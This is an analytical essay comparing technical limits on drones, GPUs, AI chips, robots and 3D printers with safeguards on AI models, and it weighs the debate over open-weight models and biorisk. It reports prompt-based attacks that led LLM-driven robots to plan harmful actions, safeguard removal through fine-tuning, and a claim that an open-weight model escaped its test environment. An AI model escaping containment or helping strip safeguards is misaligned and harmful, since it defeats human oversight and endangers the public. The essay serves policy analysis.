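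Regulators now rely more on broadcast identification, known as Remote ID. Most drones that need registration in the United States must broadcast an identification number, their position and height, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. Remote ID raises the chance of catching pilots who break the rules, much as an interlock's log does, but it doesn't stop flights or get in the way of pilots who have permission. EU rules similarly require identification and warnings for most new drones instead of a compulsory barrier.

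Remote ID is a short-range radio broadcast, so it helps only if someone nearby is receiving it. GAO found in 2024 that many police forces knew little about using it. Hobbyists' drones under 250 grams are generally exempt. An owner can also disable the broadcast, and although a drone without a signal looks suspicious, the missing signal doesn't help officers find the pilot.

DJI's voluntary limit covered so many drones because DJI had most of the market. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* puts its share at 70% and reports that the US government barred new foreign-made drones from sale in December 2025. If 70% of drones in the air were DJI's, even a perfect DJI geofence would have left 30% uncovered. As other makers replace DJI, restoring the old coverage would take an agreement among many companies or a law.

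### A mining limiter that lasted fifteen months

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining had no legal backing either. Miners earn currency by running the calculations that secure it, and in 2021 many used graphics cards to mine Ethereum, which drove up prices for gamers. Nvidia added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without affecting games. It wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Nvidia also hoped to move large miners to its specialist mining cards, according to Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*.

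| Date | Mining speed owners could reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | About 50% | Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with the limiter |
| March 2021 | 100% on that card | Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit |
| August 2021 | About 70% on cards with a revised limiter | Mining programs found a partial workaround |
| Early May 2022 | 100% on most cards | NiceHash, a mining software company, defeated the limiter |
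| Late May 2022 | 90% on the last two models | NiceHash partly defeated the newest version |

TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports the accidental release and NiceHash's progress, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports the last step.

Miners risked almost nothing by using these programs. They faced no inspections or fines, and the makers typically took only a small percentage of the earnings. If a card earned $2 a day with the limiter and $4 without it, a 1% commission would be 4 cents a day. The main obstacle was the time developers needed to find a method. Looking for a quicker solution was riskier, since one supposed unlocking tool turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

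Some miners didn't need to defeat the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a program that mined Ethereum at 70% capacity and used the rest to mine a second currency that the limiter did not restrict.

Even so, the limiter may have worked long enough to be useful to Nvidia. Ethereum changed its design and stopped rewarding miners in September 2022, four months after NiceHash's full unlock, so most limited cards had mined at reduced speed for much of the period when the limit mattered. Graphics cards were scarce and expensive in 2021 even with the limiter, and it is hard to know how much worse the shortage would have been without it.

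### A slower connection for AI chips

US export rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips for training AI that combined very fast calculation with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for Chinese customers that had slower connections. Its H800 could exchange 400 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, compared with 900 for the standard H100.

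The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s without needing to remove the limit on connections between chips. Its engineers reduced waiting time by having the chips exchange data while they were calculating. The US government had already rewritten its rules in October 2023 to concentrate on calculating performance, which also barred exports of the H800 to China. The connection limit had done what the earlier rules required, but it restricted only one part of the work, and skilled users could compensate with better software.

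### Checking where a chip is

Smugglers also bring some restricted chips into China. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate version would give exporters 180 days to do this, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

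One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports the bill and notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

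distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't speed it up beyond these limits, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, and it is probably within 1,000 km. A chip smuggled to Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, in less than 25 milliseconds.

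A smuggler could fool this check only by copying the secret key into a device that stayed near the server. That could be worthwhile for a large shipment. If AI chips cost $30,000 each, 10,000 of them cost $300 million, and a $10 million attack would add only about 3% to the price. Giving every chip its own key helps, because a smuggler who extracts keys by taking chips apart has to repeat the work for each chip. A flaw that exposed the keys through software would remove that protection.

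A smuggler can also stop the chip from responding. The authorities would still know which chip was missing, just as Virginia knows which drivers should be sending data from their speed limiters. But a chip that doesn't respond might also be broken, or be in a secure data centre with no outside connection. To deter smugglers from blocking responses, a government could require chips to slow down or stop working when they fail to respond, but a network failure might then disable lawful customers' computers.

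The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location checks would create security weaknesses in American chips. Nvidia has made a similar argument against remote shut-off switches, which it says hackers could exploit. The objection is more convincing against a shut-off switch than against a location check based on timing, because a chip only has to sign a number to prove roughly where it is and doesn't have to accept commands. Even so, any new code that answers network messages can contain mistakes.

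Limits on how customers use a chip would be harder to build. Nvidia's mining limiter had to recognise only one well-known calculation, and it still failed. A chip training a forbidden AI model does much the same arithmetic as one training a permitted model, so it would need outside information to tell them apart, and the owner would have a reason to falsify that information.

Location checks were still a proposal in the summer of 2026. An amendment by the House bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for industry to adopt them. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July that the Chip Security Act was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. A House committee had already approved a version with bipartisan support, but the fate of the Senate bill was uncertain.

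### Speed and force limits on robots

A factory robot's limits protect the people who work beside it. Under the international standard ISO 10218, a fast industrial arm normally works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. If a worker has to program it from inside the fence, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres a second. Collaborative robots, which can work without a fence, may limit the force of a collision instead. ISO's guidance estimates the highest safe speed with a simple model of the person as a mass on a spring:

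highest speed = permitted force ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness of the body part)

The combined mass depends on both bodies:

combined mass = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ person's mass + 1 ÷ robot's moving mass)

The guidance allows about 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest and assumes a chest mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's effective moving mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass of the robot and chest is 10.9 kg and the highest permitted speed is 0.54 metres a second. At 2 metres a second, the force would be about 1,040 newtons, nearly four times the permitted amount. But the robot would finish each movement in about a quarter of the time, so a factory has a daily incentive to raise the limit.

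Workers often defeat safety devices on other factory machines. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The estimate came from a survey and covers guards and door switches on many kinds of machines, so it doesn't give a tampering rate for robots. But it shows that people will disable a limit that protects them if it slows their work. A worker under pressure to meet a target may bear the danger while the employer gets most of the extra output.

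Security researchers have shown that software limits on robots can fail too. In 2017 the security firm IOActive demonstrated that an intruder on the network could change the safety settings of a widely used collaborative arm. In 2025 other researchers published a Bluetooth flaw that let attackers take control of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including a humanoid. In 2024 a team at the University of Pennsylvania used carefully worded prompts on three robotic systems that take instructions from AI language models, including a Unitree robot dog, and made them plan harmful actions they were meant to refuse. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often owners remove limits.

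Users of Unitree's Go2 robot dog have installed unofficial software to unlock programming functions that the maker reserves for more expensive versions. This defeats a commercial limit, but the same kind of access could help someone reach a safety setting. Individuals have less opportunity to alter delivery robots, because the companies that run them usually keep control of the machines and their software. If such a company wanted its robots to exceed a legal speed limit, however, it could alter the whole fleet at once.

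The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023), which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, covers altered safety software. Makers will have to protect safety software, and the hardware that carries its signals, against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must identify the safety software installed on it and collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not. This evidence should help investigators after an accident, but like an interlock's log, it will deter tampering only if someone reads it.

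The regulation also makes a company that carries out a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale take on the maker's duties for that machine. A software change can count if the maker had not planned for it and it creates a new hazard, or increases an existing risk, enough to require significant new protective measures. A technician who raised a robot's force limit in two minutes could therefore make the company responsible for the robot's safety. The European Commission's one-third guideline for AI models measures computing power rather than danger.

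### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

In 2026 New York and California passed laws to make 3D printers reject files for gun parts. Both laws bind the people who sell printers, and both respond to a rise in "ghost guns", homemade firearms without serial numbers. In 2023 American police told federal authorities about nearly 27,500 privately made guns they had recovered in crimes, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier (Lieb 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). Nobody knows how many of these were printed, because the federal figures also include guns made in other ways, such as from kits.

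| State | What happened in 2026 | Who would set the standard | When sellers would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed in May | State officials, advised by a working group | 2029, or later if blocking isn't feasible |
| California | Signed in September | Justice department, if an industry standard appears first | Between about 2028 and 2032, or never |
| Washington | Bill died in March | Attorney general | July 2027, had it passed |

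The central rule of New York's law, in New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer without blocking technology. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, called the law a potential "game changer" in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). But the rule can't take effect until officials write a performance standard. A working group has a year to recommend one, and Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* describes another nine months for the rules and a further year before they apply to sellers.

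California's law depends on a private body, ASTM International, which writes industrial standards. The state's justice department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. According to GovBuddy's text of *AB 2047* (2026), the department must act only if that standard shows that blocking is feasible. It then has two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

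An earlier version of the California bill, analysed in the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047*, would have made it a crime to disable the blocker with the intent to manufacture firearms, but legislators dropped that offence from the final law. *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from the trade site Fabbaloo, reports that August's amendments also removed fixed deadlines and a $25,000 penalty, though they extended the bill to industrial printers. Fabbaloo suspects that legislators doubted blocking would work but did not want to vote against a gun-safety bill.

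Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) set the strictest technical standard by requiring a blocker that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. The bill died on 12 March, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026) reports that the governor signed a different law on ghost guns twelve days later.

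### Does open-source firmware defeat the blocker?

Before a 3D printer makes an object, a program called a slicer divides the digital model into thin layers and turns them into thousands of simple movements. The printer normally receives only these movements and carries them out one by one. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that most printers' computers are too weak to reconstruct the object from the movements and compare it with a database of guns. The manufacturer would have to send every file to an outside server, or restrict the printer to an approved slicer that does the checking.

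Either design relies on the printer's firmware, its built-in software, to reject unchecked files. Many hobbyists already use open-source firmware such as Marlin or Klipper, which anyone can change. An owner who can install it can remove the requirement. A maker could lock the printer so that it accepts only approved firmware, but a determined owner could still replace the control electronics or build a printer from common parts. Locks on new printers also wouldn't affect the millions already in use.

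Owners might not need to change the firmware. EFF expects skilled designers to alter gun files slightly until the blocker no longer recognises them, after which less skilled people could print the altered files. Removal software for diesels spreads in much the same way. Washington's bill would have required blockers to check for modified versions of known files and to receive regular updates, which would have made old workarounds less reliable. But designers could test each new file on their own printers before sharing it.

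A stricter blocker would produce more false alarms, because many gun parts resemble pipes, hooks and other ordinary objects. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and a blocker catches 95% of those jobs but wrongly stops 1% of the rest. In a million jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. Even if it wrongly stopped only one harmless job in 10,000, about half the jobs it blocked would be harmless. Banknotes are easier to protect from copying because central banks can print a pattern on them for copiers to recognise, whereas nobody can make gun designers put such a mark in their files.

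According to Farrar in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, supporters expect the extra trouble of getting around the blocker to discourage most would-be gun makers, even if it doesn't stop everyone. That is plausible for someone who buys a printer and tries a file on impulse, but much less so for someone who prints guns to sell and can spread the cost of a workaround over many sales. The benefit depends on how many printed guns each group makes, which current crime figures don't show.

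EFF also objected that California's proposed ban on disabling the blocker would restrict repairs, tie owners to one company's products and in effect outlaw open-source firmware. The final law avoids part of this problem by omitting the ban. An owner in California may therefore replace the firmware after buying a compliant printer, although printing a gun without a licence remains a crime.

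## What carries over from vehicles to AI, and what does not

How far the record on vehicles applies to AI depends on differences such as whether a workaround can be shared or has to be repeated on each machine. A diesel workshop that knows how to defeat a truck's exhaust controls still has to alter each customer's truck, while a gun designer who alters a file until a 3D printer's blocker no longer recognises it can share that file with every printer owner.

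| Condition | Road vehicles | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Robots | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each unit need its own alteration? | Yes | No, but the provider can close a gap for everyone | No, one altered copy serves everyone | Yes, though altered software spreads easily | Usually |
| Does tampering show from outside? | Often, in exhaust or speed | To the provider | Rarely | Excess speed does, a raised force limit doesn't | A missing location reply would |
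| Does anyone know who the owners are? | Yes for cars and trucks, mostly not for e-bikes | The provider has their accounts | No | The seller usually does | The seller knows the first buyer |
| Does it need servicing or inspection? | Yes for cars and trucks | The provider runs it | No | Yes | Little |
| Can one user cause a disaster? | A serious crash | Possibly | Possibly | A serious accident | Usually only with many chips |

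Among AI systems, robots are the most like vehicles and open-weight models are the least. Hosted models are easier to control than any vehicle because they stay on the provider's servers and customers use them remotely. The provider could still weaken its own limits to win customers, though this would be closer to Volkswagen's emissions cheating than to tampering by owners.

### One altered copy serves everyone

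Each truck costs money to alter, even when the method is known. At the Dutch prices of €500–1,000 per truck, altering 1,000 trucks would cost at least €500,000. In contrast, many people can download an altered AI model without each paying to have it altered.

A safeguard that stops nearly everyone can still fail. Suppose only one person in 1,000 can remove it, and 2,000 people try. If they were truck owners, about two trucks would lose their limiters. With an open-weight model, there is an 86% chance that at least one person succeeds, and if that person publishes the modified model, the other 1,999 can use it too.

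Tricks for getting past a hosted model's refusals also spread quickly, but the provider can fix the weakness. The provider can also see who is using the model and for what, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a safer version of an open-weight model helps only if people choose to adopt it. Someone who wants the model without limits has no reason to do so.

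Attackers can also use an altered open-weight model to weaken the limits on hosted ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models. Those flaws are harder to find using only the closed models, because providers control and monitor access to them.

Robots are different because the owner has to install altered software on each machine. A company can do this across its whole fleet, so the number of owners who tamper matters less than the number of robots they control.

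### Who could notice

A truck has to use public roads, where officers can measure its exhaust or speed, but someone can run an altered AI model offline on a private computer. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) calls open-weight models "unmonitorable". *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that people who make sexual images of children with AI prefer open-weight models because offline use leaves few opportunities for moderation.

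Use of the largest models can be monitored to some extent because they need specialised hardware. Most people who want to run one would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which knows its customers even if it doesn't inspect what they run. Those customer records give the authorities something like a register of users, but only until smaller models can do the same things on a laptop.

Rules for people who modify models have the same difficulty. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider placing duties on these people. Such duties could work for a company that sells a modified model under its own name, but enforcing them against a hobbyist who uploads one anonymously would first require identifying the hobbyist.

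Repairs and periodic tests give authorities another chance to catch truck owners who have removed a limiter. A model's weights don't wear out, so a copy downloaded today will work just as well in ten years, though newer models will probably have overtaken it. Factory robots are closer to trucks because they need spare parts, and labour inspectors already visit many of the places that use them.

Chips fall somewhere in between, depending on how many a user needs. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but are much more realistic for clusters of hundreds of thousands. A smuggling case described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* supports her distinction. The network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,300 chips at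 $30,000 each. That is enough for a great deal of fine-tuning, but only a few per cent of a cluster of the size Toner describes. Other smugglers may have moved more without being caught.

### How much tampering is tolerable?

If a tenth of truck owners disable their exhaust controls, the extra pollution is about a tenth of what it would be if everyone did, as long as the trucks are similar. Some of the harm from AI also grows with the number of people who misuse it. If fewer people can use an altered model for fraud, there will probably be fewer victims, so a limit that many users evade can still prevent a lot of harm.

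A disaster that one person could cause is different, because what matters is the tampering rate among people who would try to cause it. If each acts independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

where N is the number of people who would try, t is the share of them who obtain a model without the limit, and p is the chance that each then succeeds. With 50 such people and a 1% chance each, the risk is about 39% if all of them get rid of the limit and about 10% if a fifth do. The last column of the table shows how large that share could be before the risk exceeded 1%.

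| People who would try | Chance each succeeds | Risk if all remove the limit | Risk if a fifth do | Tolerable share for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 20% |

When the risk of a disaster is small, it falls almost in proportion to the tampering rate, as pollution does, but reducing tampering loses most of its benefit when the risk is large. For example, stopping four-fifths of 500 would-be attackers still leaves a disaster more likely than not.

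The overall tampering rate is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose a million people download a model and 20,000 of them remove its limit, including all 50 who would do harm. If a new rule persuaded 10,000 harmless users to leave the limit alone, the tampering rate would fall from 2% to 1%, but the risk would stay at 39%. If the rule instead stopped 40 of the 50 dangerous users and no one else, the rate would hardly change, but the risk would fall to 10%. Among similar truck owners, it makes little difference which 10,000 stop tampering.

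The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier, because people can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Motivation still matters, since a limit may deter someone who acts on impulse.

The formula also assumes that the attackers' chances are independent, but people who use the same altered model depend on the same advice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's help is good enough. If it is, each attacker has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise they all fail. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now about 10% if all 50 remove the limit and 6.5% if a fifth do. The total risk is lower than before, but stopping four-fifths of the attackers reduces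 it by only a third.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, but Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the risk from individuals and very small groups. He multiplied the number of people who could make a known virus by the share who would try in a given year, and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

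He estimated that about 89,000 people could do this today. An AI system that taught laboratory skills and helped with planning would raise the number to 981,000 if developers added no further protections. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise less, from 0.15% to about 1%, mainly because most of the newly capable people would be less likely to try than biology PhDs. Expected deaths, averaged over all years including the many without an attack, would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

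These figures depend heavily on judgement. The 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%, and the median estimate from 11 outside reviewers was 0.6%. But at a yearly risk of around 1%, even partial protection would help a lot. If a limit kept the AI's help from four-fifths of would-be attackers, and those attackers were no more capable than the rest, the yearly risk would be about 0.33% and expected deaths about 4,400.

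*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts, also suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also had to keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against tricks, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all these measures together, so the screening, which works whether or not anyone tampers with a model, could account for most of the improvement.

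Better laboratory skills may also raise the risk of a human-caused outbreak less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, such an outbreak would be twice as likely.

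A limit that stops only amateurs could become more valuable as AI improves. *Who Should We Fear More* mathematically models attacks that require several difficult steps. When there are many steps, the most likely attacker is a powerful organisation, even though weaker groups and individuals are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, an attack can quickly become more likely to come from the weaker ones. A government laboratory could easily remove an AI model's safeguards and may not need its help anyway, but an amateur may need that help and have to rely on someone else to remove the safeguards.

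### The case that limits are futile

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands is a fragile strategy because it "relies on a single chokepoint" (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute). Nuclear controls were enormously costly but could be partly enforced because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months.

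Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that keeping a dangerous capability from spreading would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones. Officials could end up deciding what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their proposals include security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which help whether or not an attacker used AI.

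Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can reduce what authorities see without reducing the risk much, because people with no supervised alternative turn to informal channels and foreign providers. He also points out that many countries can't train advanced models, so restrictions would leave them more dependent on foreign companies. He wants chips to verify and log large computing jobs instead.

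His evidence that restrictions displace use is mostly indirect. Smuggling shows that some buyers evade export controls, but not how many buyers give up. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey was about workplace rules, not downloaded models. Tampering would also be a problem for his chip-based alternative, because removing refusals takes so little computing that an ordinary, unmonitored chip can do it.

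In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) disputes the argument that banning a model is futile once its weights are published. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says the weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, yet governments have banned guns and made the public safer. Most people would need a site like Hugging Face to download a banned model, or a cloud company to run it, and US law can reach both.

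Guns are a poor comparison for AI models, because someone has to make and transport each gun. Copyright infringement, which MacCarthy also mentions, is closer. Enforcement has made pirated films less convenient to find without eliminating them. A ban on dangerous models would probably work the same way, but a determined attacker needs only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign hosts and developers, and he wants cooperation with China. That cooperation would be essential, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

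MacCarthy is more persuasive when he says that removable safeguards are still worth requiring, because models can misbehave without any tampering. He cites researchers who reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, escaped its test environment. Safeguards against such behaviour help everyone who leaves them in place. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that it is far too early to dismiss methods of making safeguards harder to remove, though it also calls for more investment in resilience.

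### The case for a limit that only buys time

Toner agrees that permanent limits on a dangerous capability would be ineffective and a threat to freedom, but she thinks a delay is worth having. The first model with a new capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but often only a couple of years later a high-end gaming chip in a laptop is enough. A rule meant to stop novices from using AI to attack a power grid would therefore have to cover more people every year.

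Toner calls the period between the first such model and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can fix software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen it, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private at first. Nvidia's mining limiter created a similar delay.

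The buffer may be short, however. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If the same delay applied to biology, Righetti's figures imply that it would avoid 4,000 to 7,000 expected deaths each time a capability of that kind appeared. If defenders used the delay to make preparations that permanently removed a quarter of the added risk, they would avoid another 3,000 expected deaths every year.

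That depends on governments acting quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and Toner warns that a short buffer or several new threats at once could overwhelm defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, so they differ from Toner mainly over how much government control a few extra months would justify.

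### The case for the owner's freedom

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, says dissidents need models they can run themselves. In his Journal of Democracy article, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, he describes an activist using AI to plan a protest. If she used a hosted model, the company could read her questions and her government could demand them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card the provider will accept. He concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't yet powerful enough for the AI assistants activists need.

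Companies also make an economic case. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), expects an open-weight model to become basic infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did for the internet. He argues that American restrictions would ensure developers build on foreign models instead.

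Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from a gun-rights newsletter, goes further and defends a right to own AI even if it is dangerous. It argues that dangerous technology should be in many hands and that the good uses will solve the problems caused by the bad ones. The argument has some support in cybersecurity, where Kapoor and Narayanan note that powerful tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years and became important to defenders. It is less convincing for epidemics, because even a million harmless users offer no protection against one who uses AI to start an epidemic, unless some of them are developing vaccines or better ways to detect outbreaks.

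Even some people who worry about dangerous models oppose a general ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, has never advocated one, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Nvidia, which organised an industry letter defending open weights, sells the chips people use to run them.

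Most of the benefits Gladstein describes come from running a model privately, which doesn't require removing its safeguards. His activist could plan a protest just as well with a model that never learned how to make a virus. But if the developer had trained the model to avoid politics, she would need to alter it, and fine-tuning can remove that refusal in the same way as a refusal to help with weapons. Lawmakers could allow people to remove the political refusal and forbid them to remove the weapons one, whereas a safeguard that resisted all fine-tuning would prevent both.
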